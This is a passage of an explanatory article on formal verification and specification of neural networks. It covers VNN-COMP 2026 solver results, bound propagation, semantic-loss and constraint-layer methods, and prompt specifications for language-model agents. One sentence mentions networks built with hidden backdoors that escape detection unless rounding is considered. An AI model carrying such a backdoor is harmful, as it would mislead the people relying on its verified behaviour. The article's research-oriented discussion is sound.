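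CAISAR, developed by Alberti and colleagues, instead adds the rescaling to the network file as extra operations, so the solver examines a network whose inputs are in feet. This works with existing solvers but makes their task harder. Of ten ACAS Xu properties, the solver PyRAT proved six within the time limit when the numbers were already rescaled, but only two when the rescaling was part of the network. A version of another solver, Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none. Alberti and colleagues noticed this error because CAISAR can send one specification to several solvers.

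Some of the gap is harder to close. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", which a network receives as 0 or 1. To save time, people often let the solver search all the values in between as well, and it may then report a counterexample in which the input is 0.97.

### Proving that y is at most 1

The network from the VNN-LIB query is small enough to verify by hand. The basic technique is bound propagation, in which a solver computes the range of possible values one layer at a time.

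1. Both inputs are between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, and so is x₂ − x₁.
2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so each of the two ReLU results is between 0 and 1.
3. The output y is their sum, so it is between 0 and 2.

This is true, but it neither proves nor disproves that y ≤ 1. The calculation allows both ReLU results to be 1 at the same time, which can't happen, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have opposite signs.

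The solver can make progress by splitting the problem into two cases.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU result is x₁ − x₂ and the second is 0. So y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU result is 0 and the second is x₂ − x₁. So y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the property is proved. This method is called branch-and-bound. The solver calculates bounds, stops if they are tight enough to prove the property, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats the process on each part. It can split on the sign of a ReLU's input, as here, or divide the range of one of the network's inputs in half. Solvers usually also test inputs that seem likely to violate the property, since a single counterexample disproves it.

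Checking every case can be infeasible because each ReLU whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs, like those in ACAS Xu, could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. In practice, good bounds on the ReLUs' inputs determine many of the signs without splitting into cases, and most of the progress has come from improving these bounds.

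The best solvers use straight lines instead of fixed ranges. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which runs from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1. If z stands for x₁ − x₂, then

y = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

The two z terms cancel, so the solver can prove the property without splitting. Unlike the ranges, the lines show that one sum goes down when the other goes up. In a deeper network, the small gaps between the lines and the true values add up, so solvers still need to split.

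### What solvers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare their solvers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 solvers on 30 benchmarks. The 2025 competition had seven solvers and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

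Each problem in the main track consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and disproving 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Its two developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

SuperSimple, one of the entries, looks for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits a problem into smaller ones, and it still solved 46% of the problems. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while the best solvers proved 139 and disproved the other 47. Checking a property of those networks once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three solvers settled all 186 problems with less than two minutes for each.

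These are α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
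| Pictures in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all of its properties, though there were only 18 and in the easiest only one pixel changes. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet many of their properties remained unsolved. Transformers, the kind of architecture also used in language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

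The 94% figure is also not a company's chance of settling a property of its own network, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its problems. They often leave out the easiest ones, and they simplify the networks. The benchmark based on YOLO, a well-known family of object detectors, uses a much smaller version that works on 52-by-52-pixel images. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their images correctly.

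Commercial models can be far larger. Companies rarely publish the size of their best language models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters. That is almost 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 50 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. No solver in the competition handled a network close to that size. But a controller for a pump or a drone may need only a few thousand parameters, and current solvers work well on networks of that size.

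### When solvers disagree

The competition's organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. A solver that reports a property as false has to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, every solver that reported a proof of the property was wrong. If nobody finds a counterexample, a reported proof counts as correct.

Eight of the 13 solvers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 such results and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had only one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual search methods tend to miss them.

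These rules could let some errors go unnoticed. A solver called ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed to prove all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out pictures for which a search could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose faulty solvers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

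The obvious remedy is for solvers to write out their proofs so that a much simpler program can check them. Marabou can already do this. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from every solver as a longer-term goal.

Rounding causes a different kind of disagreement. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so a result can depend on the order of addition. Most solvers treat the numbers as exact, so a counterexample that only just breaks a property in the solver's calculation may not break it when the network runs.

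Earlier competitions dealt with this by allowing a small tolerance, but that changes what is being checked. The property y ≤ 1 from the small example is true, and y is exactly 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a solver could submit x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, since y is then larger than 1. The organisers would have had to accept both this counterexample and another solver's proof that the property holds.

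Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the solver still gets its points, but its answer does not count against solvers that claimed a proof. So x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would earn full points as a "counterexample" to y ≤ 1. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise and acknowledge that borderline cases remain.

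The opposite error, in which a property holds for exact numbers but fails in the program that runs on the car, matters more to a company that wants to rely on a proof. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built networks with hidden backdoors that nobody can detect without taking rounding into account. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a solver may ignore rounding only if the query uses the type "real". This makes the assumption visible, but somebody still has to decide whether it is safe.

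### No formula for a pedestrian

Of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, 11 are about some form of robustness around a given example, and they contain 2,227 of the 3,373 problems. Alberti and colleagues trace this focus to the difficulty that Bollig illustrated with pictures of dogs. The robustness formula avoids that difficulty.

A robustness property can cover only very small changes to the input. One benchmark involves a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre in a room. A proof at that scale does not cover a robot that has rolled forward by a centimetre. By comparison, the people Hu and colleagues tested could still recognise cars in pictures with heavy frost.

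Making ε much larger doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough change can make the picture show something else. A useful classifier also can't be robust everywhere. Any picture can be turned into any other by a series of small changes, so if no small change ever altered the classifier's answer, it would give the same answer for every picture. Researchers therefore prove robustness one picture at a time, and a proof for 200 pictures doesn't cover the next one the camera takes.

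Networks that are easy to prove robust tend to be less accurate. The competition included networks trained to make such proofs easier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. With ε = 2/255, one of them classified 84% of its test pictures correctly, and a solver could prove robustness for 66%. With ε = 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57% correctly, and a solver could prove robustness for 35%.

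For text, it isn't always clear what a failed proof means. One benchmark uses questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. Its designers turned each question and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. Each property required a network to classify everything in the range of values surrounding those lists the same way. The best solvers disproved 662 of the 1,080 properties, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

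The case for formal properties is much stronger in fields where people have already described the task in numbers. Several of the benchmarks come from these fields.

- **Control:** A network that flies a drone should bring it back to a stable position. Engineers can express this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that has to keep falling until the drone is stable.
- **Power grids:** A network predicts how much each generator should produce. The power that flows into each point of the grid must balance what flows out, and no line may carry more than its limit.
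- **Maintenance:** A network from Collins Aerospace estimates how long an aircraft part will last, so that an airline can schedule its replacement. One type of property requires the estimate to be within a stated range when the sensor readings are within certain ranges.
- **Databases:** A network predicts where a record is stored, and the error must stay below a limit.

Solvers did very well on these problems. α,β-CROWN settled all the ones about the drone, the aircraft part and the databases, and all but one about the power grid. Before anyone trained a network, engineers in each field knew what conditions its output should satisfy, much as they knew the requirements for the encryption routines and kernels that people verify in ordinary software.

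These proofs still depend on assumptions about the domain. The drone benchmark models the drone's motion with a second network, trained to imitate how a drone moves, instead of using the laws of physics directly. The proof therefore applies to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate. The power-grid benchmark varies the demand for electricity in a way that, its designers admit, doesn't exactly match physical laws. If a property is disproved, the network is wrong for some input, and the team has to retrain the network or build the rule into it.

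If a network controlled the brakes, the company with the pedestrian detector could write a formula requiring full braking whenever the detector reports a person in the car's path less than 15 metres ahead. It has no such formula for the detector itself, which has to decide whether there is a person in the picture.

One way to get closer is to use a second network to simulate the world. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network produces a picture of the road with a vehicle ahead from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle and four that vary the surroundings. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. Because the combined network takes the true distance as an input and outputs the estimate, it is easy to write the property that the two must be close. The largest of these combined networks has 68 million parameters, and the best solvers settled 20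 of the 21 problems, proving 8 properties and disproving 12.

With a similar generator for pedestrians, the company could state a property and try to prove it. The proof would cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges. The company would still be making a domain assumption that real streets and pedestrians look like those images, and it could check that only with recordings from the road.

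## Building requirements into the model itself

When a solver disproves a property, the team has a network that breaks the rule, and more training data won't necessarily fix it. The ROAD-R models learned only from labels that obeyed all 243 rules, yet at least 89% of their predictions still broke one. Researchers have therefore tried to use the written rule itself. They can penalize violations during training or add a constraint layer, a final layer that adjusts the model's outputs so that they always obey the rule.

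Suppose a model gives a traffic light a score of 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, and reports every colour that scores above 0.5. It reports both, which breaks the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once.

### A penalty during training

Training changes a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that normally measures how far the outputs are from the labels. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) add a second term to the loss, based on the probability that the outputs obey a rule. They treat each score as a probability and the outputs as independent of each other, which gives four possible results for the traffic light.

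| Red | Green | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Broken |
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Obeyed |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Obeyed |
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Obeyed |

The rule holds with probability 0.58, so the semantic loss is −ln(0.58), or about 0.54. It would be 0 if the rule were certain to hold. Training then minimises

ordinary loss + w × semantic loss,

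where w is a weight that the developers choose. If the green score falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the semantic loss falls to 0.07, so training pushes the network away from contradictions. The penalty also works on unlabelled pictures. But a network that never reported any colour would also avoid the penalty, so the team still needs some labelled pictures.

The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. Training reduces the total loss over many pictures, and a network can reach a low total while still breaking the rule on some of them. The loss is calculated only on training pictures, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule on new ones. The penalty for a violation can also be small. For example, two scores of 0.51 break the rule, but their semantic loss is only 0.30.

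Xu and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with the rule that each picture shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4% with only 100 labelled pictures, and from 99.34% to 99.36% with all the labels. The network that scored 78.5% was trained without the unlabelled pictures. A simpler penalty, which only rewards confident answers on those pictures, reached 96.3%. Most of the improvement with 100 labels therefore came from using more pictures, and the logical rule added about two points.

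An exact semantic loss can also require a lot of computation, because it sums over every permitted combination of outputs, and ROAD-R's rules permit about 5 million. Software can compile the rules into a circuit that reuses shared parts of the sum. According to AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), compiling large rule sets can still take too long, and a partly compiled circuit may push some scores in the wrong direction.

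An approach that takes less computation uses ideas from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. With the scores above, "not red" is true to degree 0.3 and "not green" to degree 0.4. Researchers commonly use one of three definitions of "or" to combine these values.

| Definition of "or" | Truth of "not red or not green" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel: take the larger | 0.4 | 0.6 |
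| Łukasiewicz: add, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Product: 1 minus the chance of both colours | 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 | 0.42 |

During training, the Gödel penalty pushes down only the lower of the two scores, while the Łukasiewicz penalty is zero when the scores add up to 1 or less. So a formula with one logical meaning can produce several training objectives, and the team has to pick one by experiment.

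### What the penalties did on ROAD-R

Giunchiglia and colleagues retrained their six ROAD-R models with each fuzzy penalty, and also combined the penalties with the solver that corrects predictions afterwards. These are the results for RCGRU, which had the best initial score.

| Version of RCGRU | Detection score (out of 100) | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.78 | At least 92% |
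| Łukasiewicz penalty | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Solver correction, weighted by reliability | 30.78 | None |
| Both | 31.81 | None |

The penalty improved detection but barely reduced violations, even though it is the part meant to teach the model the rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three weights for the penalty, and none reduced violations significantly. The solver removed the violations without changing detection. A team that cares about whether the model follows the rule therefore gets very little from the penalty alone.

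The one-point gain also depends on the choice of penalty. The Gödel penalty lowered RCGRU's score to 29.57, and the Łukasiewicz penalty made a different model, SlowFast, slightly worse. The published figures use the best weight and threshold in each case, which inflates them a little.

In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) studied how the benefit changes with the number of labels. They first had to solve a memory problem. A detector evaluates tens of thousands of candidate boxes per frame, and the standard calculation stores a number for every combination of box, rule and label, which they estimated would take over 100 GiB. Because most rules mention only a few labels, they skipped the empty entries and fitted the calculation into less than 25 GiB.

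| Share of labels used | Score without a penalty | Score with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| 50% | 31.6 | 34.1 |
| 75% | 33.6 | 34.4 |
| 100% | 33.4 | 34.4 |

When the model was trained with all the labels, two of the three penalties lowered the score. The researchers picked the best training round using the same videos they report results on, so differences of about a point are weak evidence. The four-point gain with 20% of the labels is more convincing, and it fits the digit results, where rules also helped most when labels were scarce.

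### A layer that cannot report both colours

A constraint layer for the traffic light can be very simple. It leaves the red score at 0.7 and caps the green score at 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the model outputs only red. This works for every picture, because if red scores above 0.5, the cap keeps green below 0.5. But it depends on the threshold being 0.5. If someone lowered it to 0.25, the model would output both colours again, because 0.7 and 0.3 are both above 0.25.

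The light may actually be green, in which case the higher score is wrong. The layer can't detect this error because its only input is the two scores. If it processed green first, it would give the right answer, keeping green at 0.6 and capping red at 0.4. The layer guarantees that the combination of colours is allowed, but not that the colour it favours is correct.

Developers can attach such a layer to a finished model or train the model with the layer in place. Training with the layer also changes what the network learns. When the true colour is green, the network can raise the capped green score only by lowering the red score, so the errors in both scores train it to lower the red score.

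Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, made this into a package for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The user supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one rule per line. If red is output 0 and green is output 1, the file contains:

```
not y_0 or not y_1
```

One function call then builds the layer. This is close to the general-purpose software called for in the manifesto. If a single network made all ten predictions, the diabetes rule would take nine lines, each requiring one year's risk to be at least as high as the previous year's.

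The PiShield paper lists three gains from training with such layers: from 0.225 to 0.241 in predicting what genes do, from 0.288 to 0.303 on ROAD-R, and from 0.430 to 0.458 in generating tables. All three results come from earlier papers by members of the same group. The ROAD-R result is from *CCN+*, in which Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues introduced the layer for logical rules.

### Artificial patients with possible blood values

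Constraint layers suit tables because the columns already have names. Companies and hospitals may want artificial records that resemble real ones, for example to avoid sharing patients' data. But a generator can easily produce a record in which a patient's highest haemoglobin reading is below their lowest.

*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer that enforces linear inequalities, which are rules that compare weighted sums of columns. The layer goes through the columns in a chosen order, calculates the range of values each may take given the earlier ones, and moves any value outside that range to the nearest limit.

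Correcting the readings in order can leave no valid value for a later one. Suppose the lowest reading must be above 5, the highest must be at least as high as the lowest, and the generator produces 3 for both. If the layer leaves the highest reading at 3, no valid value remains for the lowest. The software therefore combines the rules before training to derive an implied rule that the highest reading must also be above 5. With values to one decimal place, the layer then changes both readings to 5.1. If the generator had produced 7 for the highest and 3 for the lowest, only the lowest would change.

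They tested five generators on six datasets with up to 31 rules each. Without the layer, more than half of the rows broke a rule in 16 of the 30 combinations. Adding the layer eliminated all violations. To measure usefulness, they trained other models on the artificial rows and tested them on real data. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, averaged 0.430 across the five generators without the layer, 0.458 when they trained the generators with it, and 0.429 when they added it only after training. So a company could make an existing generator obey the rules with almost no loss of usefulness, but it would have to retrain the generator to make the data more useful.

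The layer rarely added more than 0.03 seconds per 1,000 rows, but it didn't make the rows look real. Classifiers could still distinguish them from real rows with scores between 0.90 and 0.94, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 without the layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

Linear inequalities can't express a rule such as "if the house is in this postcode, it costs more than $400,000", because the price limit applies only in some cases. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the layer to such either/or rules. A column's permitted values can then form several separate ranges, and the layer moves a forbidden value to the nearest end of one of them.

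Violations again fell to zero, including on a house-price dataset where every row from every generator had violated the rules. F1 scores improved in 19 of 20 comparisons. The largest gain was 21.4 percentage points, from 0.039 to 0.253, which is still a poor score. The new layer had a better F1 score than the older linear layer in only 13 of 20 cases.

Discarding rows that break the requirements and generating more, the alternative to the layer, lowered F1 scores in 17 of 20 cases. On the house-price data, it produced no usable rows in 24 hours. Generating 1,000 rows took 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with the layer and 0.05 to 0.15 seconds without it.

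### A less favourable test

The inventors of these layers ran most of the experiments above. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) tests the layers independently on artificial tasks with randomly generated rules. It compares an ordinary network with three alternatives: the same network with the CCN+ layer, the same network with a solver that finds the nearest permitted output, and a sequential model. The sequential model predicts the outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, but has no access to the rules.

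The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary network.

| Rules per output | CCN+ layer | Solver | Sequential model | Violations, ordinary network | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The CCN+ results are all within about one and a half standard errors of zero, so it is unclear whether the layer helped or hurt. The benefits of every method shrank with more training data. With 16,000 examples and two rules per output, the CCN+ layer lowered performance by 1.3 points, while the solver raised it by 1.7 and the sequential model by 3.9.

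On tasks with numerical outputs, Stoian and Giunchiglia's either/or layer made predictions less accurate than the ordinary network's. Its preparation step, which derives the hidden rules, timed out when there were more than two rules per output. The solver handled every case and improved accuracy.

Random rules are probably harsher than real ones, which tend to have a simple structure, and the either/or layer was designed to generate tables rather than make predictions. The benchmark can also use nearest repair to make its correct answers obey the rules, which might favour a solver that does the same. Still, the result weakens the argument that formal rules are needed for accuracy. If a better model can learn most of the rules from examples, a team that only wants accuracy has little reason to write them down. A team that needs a guarantee still has reason to, because a 0.0% violation rate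 in a test doesn't prove that the model will always obey the rules. Counting violations also requires written rules. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest putting a solver after the sequential model, which would combine the model's accuracy with a guarantee.

### Which rules a layer can enforce

| Kind of rule | Example | Can a layer guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | A light is not red and green | Yes |
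| Linear inequality | Highest reading ≥ lowest reading | Yes |
| Either/or combination of linear inequalities | In this postcode, the price is above $400,000 | Yes, if preparation finishes |
| Relation between separate examples | Two applicants who differ only in gender get the same answer | Not with these layers |
| Behaviour over time | A light that turns red stays red for at least five seconds | Not with these layers |

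In the journal version of the manifesto, Giunchiglia and colleagues describe the last two kinds as future work. Some methods can already use such rules in training, but they don't guarantee that the model will satisfy them.

A separate technique, confusingly called shielding, does enforce rules about sequences of actions, for software agents that learn by trial and error. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers supply a safety property and a model of the environment, and a program works out which actions to block. The guarantee depends on the domain assumption that the environment behaves like the model.

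Constraint layers also have a more basic limit: their rules can mention only the model's outputs or named features. A Covid-19 detector's outputs don't show whether it relied on the lungs or the shoulder, so no layer can require it to use the lungs. Similarly, the ROAD-R rules apply only to boxes that the detector has already drawn. If it fails to draw a box around a pedestrian, there are no labels to correct, and the model still complies with all 243 rules.

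### Enforcing the wrong rule

A layer that enforces requirements will enforce a wrong one as reliably as a right one. For example, ROAD-R has a rule that a traffic light cannot show red and amber together, but British lights do so just before they turn green. A model with a layer that enforces this rule could never label such a light correctly, however much data the team collects.

Software can catch some mistakes of this kind. Stoian and Giunchiglia's program reports an error if no output could satisfy all the rules, but it would miss rules that conflict only in some situations. Suppose one rule requires every traffic light to be red, amber or green, and another requires an unlit light to have no colour. The program would accept both rules because an output with no unlit lights satisfies them, but the model could then never classify a light as unlit, even if it had lost power. A person would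 have to find the conflict by considering what happens to traffic lights on real streets.

Like the solver's repairs, a layer can hide a mistake in perception, because the adjusted scores of 0.7 and 0.3 look like an ordinary red light. The team could record the original scores and raise an alarm when the layer changes them by a large amount. This alarm is more reliable if the layer was added after training. If the network was trained with the layer, training did not directly correct green scores that the layer capped, so the original scores may be unreliable.

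*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) examines a related problem in networks that read symbols from an input and pass them to a logical layer. If a network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, a layer that adds them still returns 8, so a test that checks only the sum will pass even though both readings are wrong.

### Use outside research

There is little evidence that companies use constraint layers in products. The ROAD-R and table-generation papers mention firms with finished models they can't or don't want to change, but only as possible users, and the PiShield paper expresses hope that practitioners will find the package useful. The best lead is SDV, a package for generating artificial data from the company DataCebo. According to *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026), SDV supports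 rules such as requiring that values in a column be unique or that keys in linked tables match. This shows that a supplier considers such rules worth supporting, but not how many customers write them. Simple corrections, like the line or two of code that stops a diabetes risk from falling, may well be common, because a programmer can add them without a special layer or a formal specification.

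## Specifications for language models and agents

A constraint layer needs a model with a fixed set of named outputs, such as ten yearly risks or 41 labels. A language model produces text, and it may explain a contract to one person and arrange a refund for another. Nobody can list its outputs in advance, and no single condition would make all of them correct.

Two parties specify such a model's behaviour. The company that trains it describes how it should behave in general, for instance that it should not deceive people. An application builder, such as an online shop that wants an agent to handle refunds, describes one task in a prompt, text that the model receives with each customer's message. In terms of D, S ⊨ R, the shop has to treat the model's general behaviour as a domain assumption, because it did not train the model and usually can't look inside it. That assumption may stop being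 true when the supplier releases a new version.

A programmer can compare an ordinary program with its specification because they are separate texts. When a shop uses a prompt to tell an agent whom to refund, the same text states what the shop wants and instructs the model to do it. If the agent refunds the wrong person, the shop has no second text to compare the prompt with, so it needs a separate way to check the agent's decisions.

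### Specifying a task and specifying a check

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, argue that reliable systems are hard to build out of language-model parts because specifications are missing. They compare such systems with cars, whose manufacturers can buy wheels and brakes from different suppliers because each part comes with a description of what it does and how to test it. With good specifications, engineers can verify a part, repair it, combine it with others, reuse it elsewhere and eventually let the whole system make decisions without a person watching.

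The checks matter because errors accumulate across components. Suppose a request passes through ten components, each of which gives the right result 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the final result is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a program can recognise every wrong result and make the component try once more, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole chain 97.5%, without any improvement in the components themselves. Retries help less in practice, because a model that misreads a request once may well misread it again.

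Stoica and colleagues distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check the result. In an ordinary software project, the first might be a requirements document and the second a set of tests. A request to a language model may come with both, one or neither.

| Request | Is the task clear? | Can the user check the answer? |
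|---|---|---|
| Solve x³ − x = 0 | Yes | Yes, by putting the answer back into the equation |
| What is the longest river in the world? | Yes | No, a user who doesn't know can't tell that "Mississippi" is wrong |
| How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris? | No, there is a Venice in California and a Paris in Texas | No |
| Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style | No, and the user may not know what would be good before seeing it | No |

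The user can repair the third request by adding the states and the means of transport, but still can't check the answer.

Several proposed remedies make the task clearer. The model can ask a question, or state its assumptions in the answer ("the flying time between Venice, Italy, and Paris, France, is..."). Software can also have the model answer several times and compare the results. For example, if a user asks for a program that counts how often the word "The" appears in a file, and only some of the generated programs also count "the", the different totals show that the user has to decide whether capital letters matter.

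Other remedies make the answer easier to check. Someone who asks for the fastest car, and knows that some cars exceed 300 miles per hour, can require that the car named in the answer also exceed that speed. This partial specification rules out many wrong answers but not all. When asked for code, the model could write a proof along with the program. An agent can carry out its instructions in an isolated copy of the computer, so that a mistake does no damage.

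Stoica and colleagues also suggest having a model write both a program and its tests from the same description. They think it unlikely that both would be wrong and the program would still pass. That seems too optimistic when the description is ambiguous. For example, a model that takes "The" to include "the" may write both the program and the tests that way, and the program will pass even if that reading is wrong.

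The real failures they list vary greatly in how hard they are to prevent. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for $1, and a rule that rejects any price below a minimum would have caught it. A lawyer submitted a brief with invented court cases, which a program could have caught by checking a legal database. For harmful health advice, they propose specifying the rules for "safe" advice, but writing those rules is most of the difficulty.

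The paper argues for better specifications but doesn't measure whether they lead to better systems. Its best evidence is that o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, did particularly well on problems with answers that are easy to check. The comparison with ordinary software is less helpful, since Stoica and colleagues accept that most software relies on tests of common cases. Programmers can still combine and reuse its parts. One likely reason is that an ordinary component usually behaves the same way every time, so a programmer can learn what it does by trying it. This is harder with a language model, which may answer the same question differently on another day.

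### One refund agent at four degrees of formality

The refund agent's specification can take any of the four forms that the office door's did. The figures are invented.

| Degree | Specification for the refund agent | How to tell whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | A prompt: "Be friendly, and refund only customers who are entitled to it." | Somebody's judgement |
| Measurable requirement | On cases like last year's, the agent makes the right decision at least 95% of the time. | A set of past cases with known answers, and a count |
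| Executable check | Each reply contains a decision ("refund", "refuse" or "ask a person") and an amount from 0 to 500. | A program checks every reply |
| Logical formula | □(refund(o, a) → a ≤ paid(o)) | Software checks every payment before it goes out |

The formula means that if the agent refunds an amount a for an order o, the customer paid at least a for o. The shop will probably put most of its effort into the first row, because writing a prompt requires no special skill.

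### What happens when a prompt leaves something out

A prompt for a trip adviser may not say to mention visas, but a traveller who isn't told about them may get stuck at the border. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that a prompt omits.

Yang and colleagues collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising on trips and describing products. Some came from real prompts, and a language model generated others from possible failures or from the mistakes of smaller models. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three people considered it important. They then wrote prompts that each contained 10 of a task's 20 requirements, so that every requirement appeared in some prompts but not others. Scripts and a language model checked the outputs, and the language model's judgments matched those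 of human checkers 95.6% of the time.

When a requirement was left out, the models met it 22.6% less often on average. In 41.1% of cases, they still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. They were best at guessing requirements about format, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and much worse with those that apply only in some situations, such as warning about bad weather (22.9%).

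These guesses can fail when a model is updated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to write text that readers can skim. An application developer who had never asked for skimmable text would probably not have tested for it either.

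Stating every requirement in the prompt makes models follow them less reliably. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained just one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3, a smaller open model, met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o largely stopped using analogies and examples when the prompt contained many other instructions.

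Yang and colleagues had more success with software that searches for the best set of requirements to include in the prompt. It raised Llama's average by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. A second program, which rewrites the prompt using a separate score for each requirement, raised the average by 5.8 points. To use either program, somebody has to write down every requirement, including those the final prompt omits, and a check for each one. The complete list then serves as the specification, and software can rewrite the prompt whenever the model changes.

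All the models in the study are old, and newer ones can probably follow more instructions at once. The requirements are also mixed, since each needed only one vote out of three to be kept. The difference between stated and omitted requirements is likely to last longer than the exact percentages, because a supplier that changes a model's default behavior cannot know which parts of it each customer relies on.

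A more recent blog post, *Software engineering of prompts*, describes the same problem from a practitioner's perspective. Adding a rule to fix one error sometimes causes another, and a prompt that worked on GPT-4 may not work on GPT-5.4. Still, most of the non-programmers the author knows who build with prompts are happy with limited testing, because a flawed system is much better than none. For them, writing a longer specification would delay something they already find useful.

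### Evaluation sets with a pass mark

A shop that wants to test its agent can collect past cases, decide the right answer for each and run the agent on them. Alenezi defines an evaluation-led specification as a dataset, a set of metrics and a threshold for each metric. In evaluation-led development, a team writes this specification first and tests against it again after every change to the prompt, model or data. This is closer to the pyramid process than most machine-learning practice is, although it uses scored examples instead of formulas.

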